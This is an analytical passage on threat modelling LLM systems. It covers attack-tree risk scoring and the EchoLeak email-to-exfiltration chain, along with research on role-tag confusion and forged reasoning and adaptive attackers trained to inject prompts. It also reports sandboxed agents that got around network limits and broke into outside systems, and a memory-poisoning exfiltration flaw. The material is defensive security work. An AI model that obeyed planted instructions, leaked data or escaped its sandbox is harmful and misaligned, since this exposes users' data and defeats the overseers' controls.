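A risk is normally as likely as its easiest attack path. Misdiagnosis gets a 4 because direct prompt injection could cause it, even though model tampering is less likely. Unauthorized procedures get a 3 because an injected prompt usually isn't enough, since the orchestrator also has to carry out the model's instruction without a second check.

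The impact ratings are open to challenge. One example of wrong medication advice is an injected instruction to ignore an allergy warning and continue with penicillin. A severe allergic reaction can kill, and life-threatening harm rates a 5 on the impact scale. A 5 would raise the score for wrong medication advice from 16 to 20, the same as misdiagnosis. Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the ratings themselves and planned to have clinicians and security practitioners review them.

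### Adding defenses and CVSS scores

The third paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), turns these attack trees into attack-defense trees, which attach each defense to the step it makes harder. It also replaces the 1–5 likelihood ratings with scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

Part of a CVSS score is exploitability, or how easy the flaw is to use. It depends on four metrics, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* sets a weight for each value:

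| Metric | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC): whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR): the access needed beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI): whether someone else has to act | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

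The weights for privileges apply when an attack stays within one security domain, as Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout. The formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The highest possible result is 3.89, for an attack over the network that needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user.

To score a leaf of the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and copy its metrics. They then work upward:

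- OR takes the highest score among the children, since the attacker will choose the easiest way.
- AND takes the lowest, since the hardest requirement holds the attacker back.
- Ordered AND, or SAND, also takes the lowest, but the steps have to happen in sequence.

*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave SAND its first formal foundation. Nagaraja and Bahsi use SAND to join preconditions to execution and add their own rule: the execution step has the same attack complexity, low or high, as most of its preconditions, with a tie counted as high.

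A defense changes one or more metrics at a leaf. For example, a second login factor raises the privileges that an account thief needs from low to high, and a human approval step changes user interaction from none to required. For defenses that attackers sometimes get past, this is more realistic than pruning a branch, as in the slides on *STRIDE-AI*. Logs and alerts don't change the score, because they help a hospital respond to an attack but don't make the attack harder to carry out.

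The calculation includes impact only at the root. If an attack seriously damages one of confidentiality, integrity and availability and does not affect the other two, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The final score is impact plus exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place.

### The record-leak tree, worked through

Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate the method with a small tree for leaking patient records:

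```
Leak patient records (SAND)
├── 1. Compromise the prompt channel (OR)
│      ├── Be a malicious user
│      └── Intercept the web session
└── 2. Inject a prompt
```

The same steps appear in their full trees with these metrics:

| Step | AV | AC | PR | UI | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Network | Low | Low | None | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84 |
| Interception | Network | High | None | None | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22 |
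| Prompt injection | Network | Low | None | None | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 |

Without defenses, the calculation goes like this:

1. The OR node takes the higher of 2.84 and 2.22, which is 2.84.
2. One precondition has low complexity and the other high. The tie counts as high, so the injection step changes to high complexity and falls from 3.89 to 2.22.
3. The SAND node takes the lower of 2.84 and 2.22, which is 2.22.
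4. The final score is 3.60 + 2.22 = 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9.

Now suppose a member of staff has to approve each release of a record. The injection step needs user interaction, so its exploitability becomes:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

The SAND node takes the lower of 2.84 and 1.62, so the final score is 3.60 + 1.62 = 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3.

The other defenses in the paper would have no effect here on their own. Tighter limits on each account would reduce the malicious user's score from 2.84 to 1.23, but interception would still be available with a score of 2.22, so the total would stay at 5.9. Prompt filters are supposed to raise the complexity of the injection step, but the tie has already raised it.

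The tie rule can also lower the risk score when the attacker gains a second option, although an extra option can't make an attack harder. Without interception, the only precondition left would have low complexity. The injection step would stay at 3.89, the path would score 2.84, and the final score would be 6.5. Adding interception lowers the final score to 5.9. A cautious rule would count ties as low complexity, because high complexity makes the system look safer. Nagaraja and Bahsi count ties as high and call the rule conservative.

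### Four sets of defenses

Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defenses on two branches of the medical-procedures tree. They rated the cost of each control from 1, a small configuration change by one engineer, to 4, an organization-wide program. Exploitability is in parentheses.

| Defenses | Prompt injection | Cost | Orchestration errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 (3.89) | – | 7.5 (3.89) | – |
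| Main preconditions | 6.5 (2.84) | 3 | 6.5 (2.84) | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 (1.62) | 2–3 | 5.3 (1.62) | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 5.9 (2.22) | 1–3 | 5.3 (1.62) | 2–4 |
| All preconditions and execution | 5.3 (1.62) | 2–4 | 5.3 (1.62) | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first set of defenses ties each login to a known device. The second set adds two-factor login, short-lived sessions, tighter permissions for accounts and keys, and better encryption. The execution-only set cleans up the text, puts instructions and data in separate marked fields, and blocks wording that tries to override the instructions. The last set combines the second set with human approval of high-impact actions.

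Human approval doesn't improve on the second set, because the preconditions are already the hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a strength of the method, because a team can use it to identify unnecessary protection before paying for it.

That warning could be dangerous here, because the tree treats control of the prompt channel as a precondition for every prompt injection. An attacker who plants an instruction in a public medical article doesn't need a doctor's password or a position on the hospital's network, so the second set of defenses wouldn't hinder the attack. If indirect injection had its own branch, and the attacker could edit a source that the assistant reads, it would score 7.5 on the paper's metrics both with no defenses and with the second set. The execution defenses would lower the score to 5.9, and human approval, the set that looked redundant, would lower it to 5.3,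 the best result of the four.

The costs are also hard to compare, because the table gives the range across the individual controls in a set, not their total. For prompt injection, the first set costs 3 and the second costs "2–3", so the second looks no more expensive even though it includes the first set's control and five others. Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted to find the greatest reduction in risk per unit of cost, but a ranking from 1 to 4 can't provide that.

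Metrics with only a few possible values also don't show how well a defense works. The three execution defenses against prompt injection all set attack complexity to high, so by this arithmetic, using only separate fields, which has the lowest cost at 1, would achieve as much as using all three. A filter that stops one attack in ten would get the same score as one that stops nine in ten.

### What trees add to a threat list

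Even without the scores, the structure of the trees shows when several attacks depend on the same weakness. Weak authentication is a precondition for session mismanagement and orchestration errors in the first tree, for stolen model sessions in the second, and for all seven branches of the third. In a flat list, it might appear as one conventional threat among dozens, and a team worried about AI-specific threats might leave it until last.

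A shared weakness isn't always a chokepoint, though, because a chokepoint is a step that every path has to go through. In the tree for denied access, weak authentication is one of several preconditions joined by OR, and another, interfaces that accept unlimited requests, is just as easy to exploit. If the hospital fixed only authentication, the score for that tree's preconditions would stay at 3.89.

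Trees can also show that the best place for a defense is somewhere other than where the attack begins. An unauthorized scan, for instance, requires both an injected prompt and an orchestrator that acts on the result. The hospital could have ordinary code check for a doctor's order before booking any scan, whatever the model outputs. If a list put "prompt injection" and "orchestration error" in separate rows, readers might not notice that this one check protects against the two together. Poisoning a model during fine-tuning depends on three conditions joined by AND: the attacker can reach the training data, the hospital plans to retrain, and nobody filters the data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the attack.

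Researchers had already drawn attack trees for machine learning pipelines. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) starts from security objectives, such as protecting the integrity of raw data, and maps the points where an attacker could reach the pipeline. The trees help a team choose defenses during design and check them once the system is built. Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, organized their trees around violations of confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, and rated the risk at each node. Nagaraja and Bahsi assign impact only at the root, so they can use a step such as a stolen session in several trees without counting its harm more than once.

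### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers disagree about whether CVSS suits attacks on language models at all. For *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 such attacks, eight of each of seven types. They had three language models score the attacks under CVSS and three other systems, then checked the reasoning. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56. Most other CVSS metrics also varied little within each type of attack, and only attack complexity varied much.

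A metric that is nearly always the same doesn't help rank attacks. But the final scores varied more than this suggests, with the eight poisoning attacks alone ranging from 5.3 to 9.3. One reason is the scope metric, which records whether an attack spreads to another security domain. Nagaraja and Bahsi hold scope constant, so they have even less variation for ranking attacks.

Their own results don't support their reply that CVSS becomes informative when it scores whole paths instead of single attacks. Before any defenses, 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees score 7.5, the highest score the method can give when each goal has one serious kind of impact. The OR rule makes this likely because a single easy option is enough to raise a whole set of alternatives to the maximum.

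Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and say that equal scores don't mean equal risks. They put more weight on how scores change after a defense and on where the problem is in the tree. They are right to emphasize the location, but the tree shows that without any numbers. The score changes depend on the same coarse metrics and the flawed tie rule.

The two papers from March 2026 also rank two attacks differently. In the likelihood ratings, intercepting a web session gets a 3 and model tampering gets a 2 or 3. In the CVSS version, tampering scores 7.5 and interception 5.9. The system and the researchers are the same, so the choice of scoring method was enough to reverse the order.

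Much of this scoring depends on judgment. Nagaraja and Bahsi decided which known flaws resembled each step and used the worst case when there were several. Where no flaw matched, they adapted the metrics of a similar one. For prompt flooding, they derived the metrics themselves because the closest CVE had no official score.

The rules for combining scores are also a choice. *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining*, a 2024 paper on generating the trees automatically, notes that researchers don't agree on what attack trees formally mean. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) suggests scoring a chain of flaws by its least restrictive exploitability, whereas Nagaraja and Bahsi use the hardest step. In FIRST's example, a remote flaw gives the attacker the local access that a second flaw requires. The chain's exploitability would be 2.84 under FIRST's rule and 1.83 under the hardest-step rule. FIRST's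 rule makes more sense there, because the attacker has already met the second flaw's requirement. The hardest-step rule is better when the second step is difficult for some other reason, such as rare timing. Neither rule makes a path harder simply for having more steps, unlike Schneier's method of adding up the attacker's costs.

FIRST also warns that CVSS measures the severity of a flaw and should not be the only basis for judging risk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a broader score for each deployment, based on exposure, feasibility, impact, the maturity of the defenses, and how well staff can observe the system's behavior. Maturity includes whether anyone has tested a defense and whether it holds up against attackers who adapt. The survey doesn't specify how to combine these factors, so the score is more useful as a checklist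 than as a formula.

Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks, so their scores after each defense are predictions. Testing could also show why an attack fails. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) separates attacks that fail because the model recognizes malicious content from those that fail because the agent's software blocks the action. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A hospital could run a similar test by planting an instruction in a copy of the assistant's knowledge base and recording whether the model follows it and whether the orchestrator then acts on the result.

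## Where the trust boundary lies when retrieved text enters the prompt

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security ran a test of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's email and documents. They found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider get confidential company data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

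Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that Microsoft found no evidence of anyone using the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect that the attacker needed no account and no help from the user.

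### From an outsider's email to an outside server

The data took this route:

1. The outsider's email arrived in the employee's mailbox like any other.
2. The employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot put the question, the documents and the email into one context window.
4. The model followed instructions in the email and wrote an answer containing an image, with confidential text in the image's web address.
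5. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address out. The browser could contact only approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft service, passed the request on to the attacker's server.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls this an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the organization should not be able to reach data inside it.

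Microsoft already had a filter to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, but it missed this one because the email's instructions seemed to be addressed to the employee. Such filtering is hard because office email is full of instructions, and a request like "please send me the latest figures" may be innocent.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which data leaked only if the user clicked a link. Willison (2025) had seen the same pattern in about a dozen products and lists its three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. In a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the outgoing request came from the service's computers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers might not have detected it.

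### The retrieval system on a diagram

Microsoft hasn't published the details of how Copilot's search works, so this diagram shows a typical retrieval system. Ingestion splits documents into passages, and the index stores them in a searchable form. The retriever picks the passages that best match a question, and prompt assembly is the ordinary code that builds the context window. The dashed lines mark trust boundaries.

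```
Outsiders                Employees
    │                        │
- - │ - - - - - - - - - - -  │ - - - - - - - -
    ▼                        ▼
Mailboxes          Shared files and chats
    │                        │
    └───────────┬────────────┘
                ▼
            Ingestion
                │
                ▼
              Index
                │
                ▼
            Retriever ◄─────── Employee's question
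                │
                ▼
         Prompt assembly ◄──── Vendor's instructions
                │
                ▼
              Model
                │
                ▼
          Output display ────► Employee
                │
- - - - - - - - │ - - - - - - - - - - - - - -
                ▼
       Outside web servers
```

The arrow at the bottom shows that displaying the answer can also send data out. It is easy to forget, because a modeler who thinks of the answer as something the employee reads would end the diagram at the employee.

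| Part | Who can write to it | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Anyone who knows the address | The owner can read the mailbox |
| Shared files and chats | Employees, and any guests | Everyone with access to the file or channel can read it |
| Index | The ingestion program, which copies text by all of these people | The retriever searches with the permissions of the employee who asked |
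| Context window | The vendor, the employee, and the author of every retrieved passage | None, because the model reads everything in it |
| Displayed answer | The model | The employee's browser makes any requests that the answer triggers |

In EchoLeak, Copilot searched as the employee, who was allowed to read both the email and the internal documents, so no permission check failed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* warns of a different problem, in which a retrieval system gives users documents they shouldn't see, and fixing it would not have stopped EchoLeak.

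The email's author had no permission to read the internal documents, but the system never checked this. Once the email was in the context window beside those documents, its author could use the employee's access. Security engineers call a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate privileges, and someone without them tricks it into using them. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it.

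Based on the table, a team can check on paper whether someone who can write to one source is forbidden to read another whose text can end up in the same context window. If so, and the output can reach that person, there is a path like EchoLeak's.

Harmful retrieved text can come from an insider. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) mentions a 2024 case in which a message in a public Slack channel made Slack's assistant leak data from private channels.

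The town council has the same problem if its retrieval system adds past pothole reports to the context window. A resident can write a description but has no right to read the neighbors' phone numbers in those reports. The resident can't see the numbers while only the clerk reads the model's summary, but the model could reveal them if the council later lets it write a reply to the resident.

### Role tags inside the context window

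A boundary between the employee's question and the retrieved email would have to lie inside the context window. Most chat models already have something that looks like one. The application wraps each piece of text in role tags, special markers that show where the text came from. The roles are usually system (the application developer's standing instructions), user, the model's answers, the model's reasoning, and tool output, which includes retrieved documents. Model developers train models to give each role a different level of authority, so that a model can use tool output to inform its answer but never follows instructions in it.

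Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these roles. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers which tag a token was in. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on those numbers.

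They then gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening that included a model's reasoning, keeping the words the same and changing the tags. The last column shows the probe's average probability that gpt-oss-20b represented the reasoning passages as its own reasoning.

| Tags | Reasoning passages represented as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| All removed | 83% |
| Whole conversation tagged as the user's | 85% |

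In the correctly tagged version, the user's text scored only 3% on the same measure, so the probe could tell the roles apart. But removing or falsifying the tags made almost no difference, and the model seemed to recognize reasoning by its style.

The next test was closer to a retrieved email. Ye and colleagues put user-written text from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). The probe gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. If the tags had worked, the probability of the user role would have been close to zero.

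### From confusion to successful attacks

A model might misread a role internally and still behave well, so Ye and colleagues also ran attacks. They had an agent summarize web pages containing a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with one of 212 wrappers, some of which simply labeled the text as coming from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe detected the least sign of a user in the command, and 70% when it detected the most.

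A wrapper might also persuade a model for some unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues partly ruled this out by comparing only wrappers that made the same claim about who was speaking, and the probe still predicted which attacks would work.

In another experiment, researchers added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning to a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models' compliance didn't depend on the quality of the arguments.

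The probes covered only four models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may track roles better. For these four, though, a threat modeler could not treat the tags as a trust boundary, because outsiders can get past them by imitating a user's style.

### Databases and confusable deputies

David C argues that the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection. A database distinguishes commands from data, so sending them separately ensures that it never runs the data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to favor instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

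Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this claim is slightly too strong. The probes could detect the tags, so the tags do leave a trace inside the model, but style outweighs it.

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but he thinks they can only make a language model's confusion less likely or less harmful. Prompt injection would therefore remain a residual risk in a threat model whatever defenses the team adds, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a product where that risk is unacceptable.

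He also worries that companies are adding language models to products as quickly as developers once added databases to websites. SQL injection became common because those developers built in the databases before protecting them, and it took about a decade of breaches to improve the usual practice.

### The forgeability theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, turn a similar argument into a theorem. It makes two assumptions:

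1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream of tokens.
2. The system decides what counts as a command using only the content of those tokens and the model's internal computation. No trusted component outside the model checks a tamper-proof record of where each piece of text came from.

Under these assumptions, no learned way of separating commands from data is safe from forgery. For any such method, an attacker could write some text *x* for which

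P(the system treats *x* as a trusted instruction) > 0

Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof. Because the attacker controls the text, they can write it to evade a rule that judges text by its content. The same applies to a second model used to protect the first, if it reads the same text.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because a language model normally gives every possible output at least a tiny probability, so the probability of following a planted instruction would hardly ever be exactly zero. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish whether that probability is one in two or one in a billion, how hard the right text would be to find, or how well a trained defense could work. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that such defenses can help and that not every system will be compromised.

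Role tags don't avoid the second assumption. An application can stop an outsider from forging a tag by stripping anything that resembles one from an incoming email, but the effect of the genuine tag still depends on the model. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the tool tags were genuine but had little effect on the models. Bhattarai and Vu contrast this with a computer's processor, which looks up whether it may run the content of memory in a permission that the content can't change, rather than guessing from the content itself.

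### Training models to rank instructions

The main reply to these arguments is that developers can train a model to obey the system's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a retrieved document. OpenAI researchers proposed this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024, and recent models follow it much better than older ones.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting injections and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

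- In an automated exercise based on a 2025 public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. All the contest's original human-written attacks failed.
- GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of attacks that used forged reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- On strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

The second result concerns the same weakness Ye and colleagues found. They argue that this kind of training teaches models to recognize familiar attacks but not to identify who is speaking, so new attacks will keep getting through. The third result is some evidence against that, because the improvement carried over to tasks the model had never trained on. But many attacks still worked, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

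Anthropic also reported progress in June 2026, saying that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

A single attack success rate can mislead, because it depends on what the model is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

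### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, which a developer can train against. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Two studies from August and September 2026 show how much difference this makes.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions in a separate type of message reserved for untrusted data. They showed the model text containing an injection, then scored each token of its answer by how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. An attacker trained specifically against the defended model and given ten tries per case succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 94.0% against the best earlier defense of this kind. The model remained about as useful as before.

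Peng and colleagues assume that the application already knows which text is trusted. For Copilot, that would mean recording that an email came from outside and keeping that record attached to the email through ingestion, indexing and retrieval.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a stronger attacker. An attacker model learns from its successes, and when earlier methods trained one directly against GPT-5.6, it learned nothing because every attempt failed. Yin and colleagues instead trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, against a series of increasingly resistant targets, so that it always had some successes to learn from. The last two targets were versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. The researchers tested the attacker on 560 cases in which an agent reads planted text while doing tasks such as shopping or managing code.

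| Target | One try | Within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The attacker had never trained against GPT-6-Luna, Gemini, DeepSeek or SecOPD. A standard fixed attack failed every time on the first three and succeeded 3.6% of the time on SecOPD, so a team that relied on it would have concluded that all four models were nearly immune.

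The 9.0% and 87.1% for SecOPD come from different benchmarks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much stronger the new attacker is. The same caution applies to the under 4% for GPT-5.6 and the 45.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Still, in both cases a defense that looked strong in its developers' tests did much worse against an attacker that someone else trained.

The figures for Terra also show why a team shouldn't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from an average success rate. If every attempt had the same independent 18.3% chance of success, attacks would succeed in about 87% of cases within ten tries. They succeeded in only 45.0%, because some cases were much easier to attack than others. The ten-try rate was 58.3% for code management and 31.7% for shopping. A team would have to test its own product to know how easy it is to attack.

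Models that resist injections can still become less useful when they encounter them. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested mostly smaller or older models, an average of 19.6% of attack runs succeeded. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 8.4%, but the model satisfactorily completed just 52.6% of its tasks when it encountered an injection, compared with 75.0% when it didn't. An attacker who fails to take control may therefore still disrupt the work, which STRIDE classifies as denial of service.

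### Where to draw the line

Based on current evidence, a modeler should draw the trust boundary around the whole context window, with no further boundaries inside it. Retrieved text crosses the boundary when the application adds it to the prompt, and the model's output crosses it when it leaves. The threat model should list role tags and training as defenses that make an attack less likely.

| Place | What the modeler can assume | What the modeler can't assume |
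|---|---|---|
| Before prompt assembly | Ordinary code can record who wrote a passage and leave it out | Everything in an internal store was written by insiders |
| Inside the context window | Tags and training stop many attacks | Text will keep to its role, or one author's text is safe from another's |
| After the model | Ordinary code can check or block the output | The output reflects only what the user asked for |

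A cautious approach is to treat the output as if the least trusted author in the context window had written it after reading everything else there. For EchoLeak, that would be the outsider, after reading the company's internal documents. Such a person should not be able to choose which web addresses an employee's browser contacts. The list of approved sites was the right kind of defense, but one site on it forwarded requests anywhere, so the list did not limit where data could be sent.

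The vendor's instructions are inside the same boundary and may leak too. Serpa and colleagues put a secret code in the system instructions of 363 models and ordered them to protect it. Using an AI agent to persuade the models, they got the code out of 296. Their attacks came from the user, not from a retrieved document, but in either case passwords and keys should stay out of the context window.

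David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the internal documents for the rest of its answer once it read an outsider's email. Ordinary code can enforce the rule because it can identify each passage's source before passing the text to the model.

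The rule makes assistants less useful, though. An employee may well want an assistant to compare a customer's email with the company's price list, which requires both in one context window. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's searches, with some loss of usefulness. A company can also split the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. If it keeps private and untrusted text in the same context window, it can still block routes for leaking data by having the display show plain text and load nothing from outside.

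The town council can be less strict because the stakes are low. A resident's text can share a context window with the council's instructions if the only result is a summary for the clerk, and a trained model will resist most pranks. The council should remove phone numbers from past reports before adding the reports to the prompt, since the model doesn't need the numbers to summarize a pothole report.

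## Treating the model as a possible attacker in tool-using agents

A threat modeler can represent the model itself as an attacker if anyone whose text reaches the context window may have shaped its output. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) introduced this approach as Models-As-Threat-Actors and presented it as an extension of ordinary security practice. The article is signed with a blog username, but NCC Group's *Building trust by design for secure AI applications* credits it to David Brauchler, a technical director at the company, which tests clients' software for security flaws.

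A year later, in the conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) reduced the method to one step, in which the analyst replaces every model on the diagram with an attacker and sees what changes. For a more precise answer, the analyst can replace only the models that receive untrusted data.

### What a hostile model could reach

Suppose a company's customers can ask a model questions about their finances. Ordinary requests go through a frontend, which lets customers see only their own records. The model has its own connection to the backend and can read several customers' records at once, because its job includes comparing them.

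```
Customer ──► Frontend ──► Backend ──► All customers' records
                │            ▲
                ▼            │
              Model ─────────┘
```

An ordinary diagram shows the model as another process inside the trust boundary. An attacker who takes the model's place can read or change anything the backend allows the model to touch. The frontend's check doesn't help, because the attacker bypasses it. Instructing the model to keep records private doesn't help either, because an attacker would ignore the instruction.

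nccdavid recommends giving the model no more access than the person using it, and enforcing this with ordinary access controls. In the version Brauchler calls trust binding, the backend attaches the customer's identity to every request from the model, and the login details never enter the context window. A manipulated model could still try to retrieve a stranger's records, but the backend would reject the request. The model could compare several people's records only for a user entitled to see them all, such as an accountant.

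Trust binding protects customers from each other's requests, but a stranger may still be able to use a customer's permissions by writing text that the model reads, such as a payment reference.

Designers can sometimes keep a model in a system even when they treat it as an attacker. Another of nccdavid's examples is a model that stops a factory when it judges conditions to be life-threatening. An attacker in its place could keep the machines running through an emergency. The factory can keep the model and add ordinary code that halts production under conditions known to be dangerous. That code also protects workers if the model makes a mistake.

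*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, applies the same principle whether the cause is an outsider, an error or the model's own misaligned goals. It describes an incident with no outside attacker, in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could contact the internet. They used it to communicate between sandboxes and get around the network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which runs a model hub, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

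An analyst who treated only the models that read untrusted text as possible attackers could have missed this risk. Treating every model that way would have led the analyst to ask what an attacker inside a sandbox could do with the package service.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model

For cases like the stranger's payment reference, nccdavid proposes splitting the work between two models. Consider a shopping assistant that can buy products and also summarize reviews:

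1. A customer asks the privileged model, which can make purchases, for a summary of the reviews.
2. The model writes a reply with a placeholder where the summary should go, and requests the summary.
3. Ordinary code sends the reviews to an exposed model, which can't make purchases or see confidential data.
4. Once the privileged model has finished, the code replaces the placeholder with the summary and shows the reply to the customer.

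The privileged model never reads the reviews or the summary, so a malicious review can distort the summary but can't cause a purchase. NCC Group points out in a follow-up article that the privileged model and the one that summarizes the reviews can be copies of the same model with different tools.

This protection has several drawbacks. The summary has to stay hidden from the privileged model for the rest of the conversation, because it could contain an instruction from a review. If the customer asks which complaint in the summary is the most serious, the privileged model can't answer.

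The exposed model can pass information to the privileged one only in a form that can't carry an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. Ordinary code has to check the form. In one of Brauchler's examples, the exposed model reads reviews of raincoats and returns only a product number. A planted review could still influence which raincoat it picks, so the customer has to confirm the purchase.

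The design also has a single point of failure. If untrusted text reaches the privileged model by some other route, the application is no safer than one with a single model. Some agents also need to follow instructions they find during a task, such as the documentation for a program they have to use. Hiding that documentation behind a placeholder would make the task impossible.

In the summary of his 2025 talk, Brauchler says that such designs "completely mitigate" injection attacks. His 2024 article says that splitting the models doesn't solve the problem universally, which seems more accurate because an attacker can still change what the customer reads. NCC Group bases its advice on testing dozens of applications but gives no success rates.

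### What agents add to the diagram

An agent needs at least three things on its diagram that a simple chatbot may not:

| Addition | What to draw | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | A data store that the model writes to now and reads in later conversations | Whose text could have led to this entry? |
| Delegated authority | The permissions that apply to each tool call | Could the author of the text in the context window have made this call directly? |
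| Tool descriptions | A flow from the tool's supplier into the context window | Who can change the description after the user approves the tool? |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example of the first, a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. The app needed to read malicious text from an untrusted website or document only once to save it in its memories. From then on, it sent the user's conversations to an outside server by including them in the web address of an invisible image. A diagram of a single conversation would have shown the memory store as a trusted record of the user's preferences.

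Delegated authority is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. A request may begin with one person's permissions and end with a tool with much broader ones.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. They explain what each tool does, and the application puts them in the context window so the model can choose between tools. If the town council connected its pothole agent to a mapping company's tool, the company would write part of the agent's context window before any resident reported a pothole.

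### STRIDE on the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The user's application contains a client, which connects to programs called servers. Each server offers tools and sends descriptions of them to the client.

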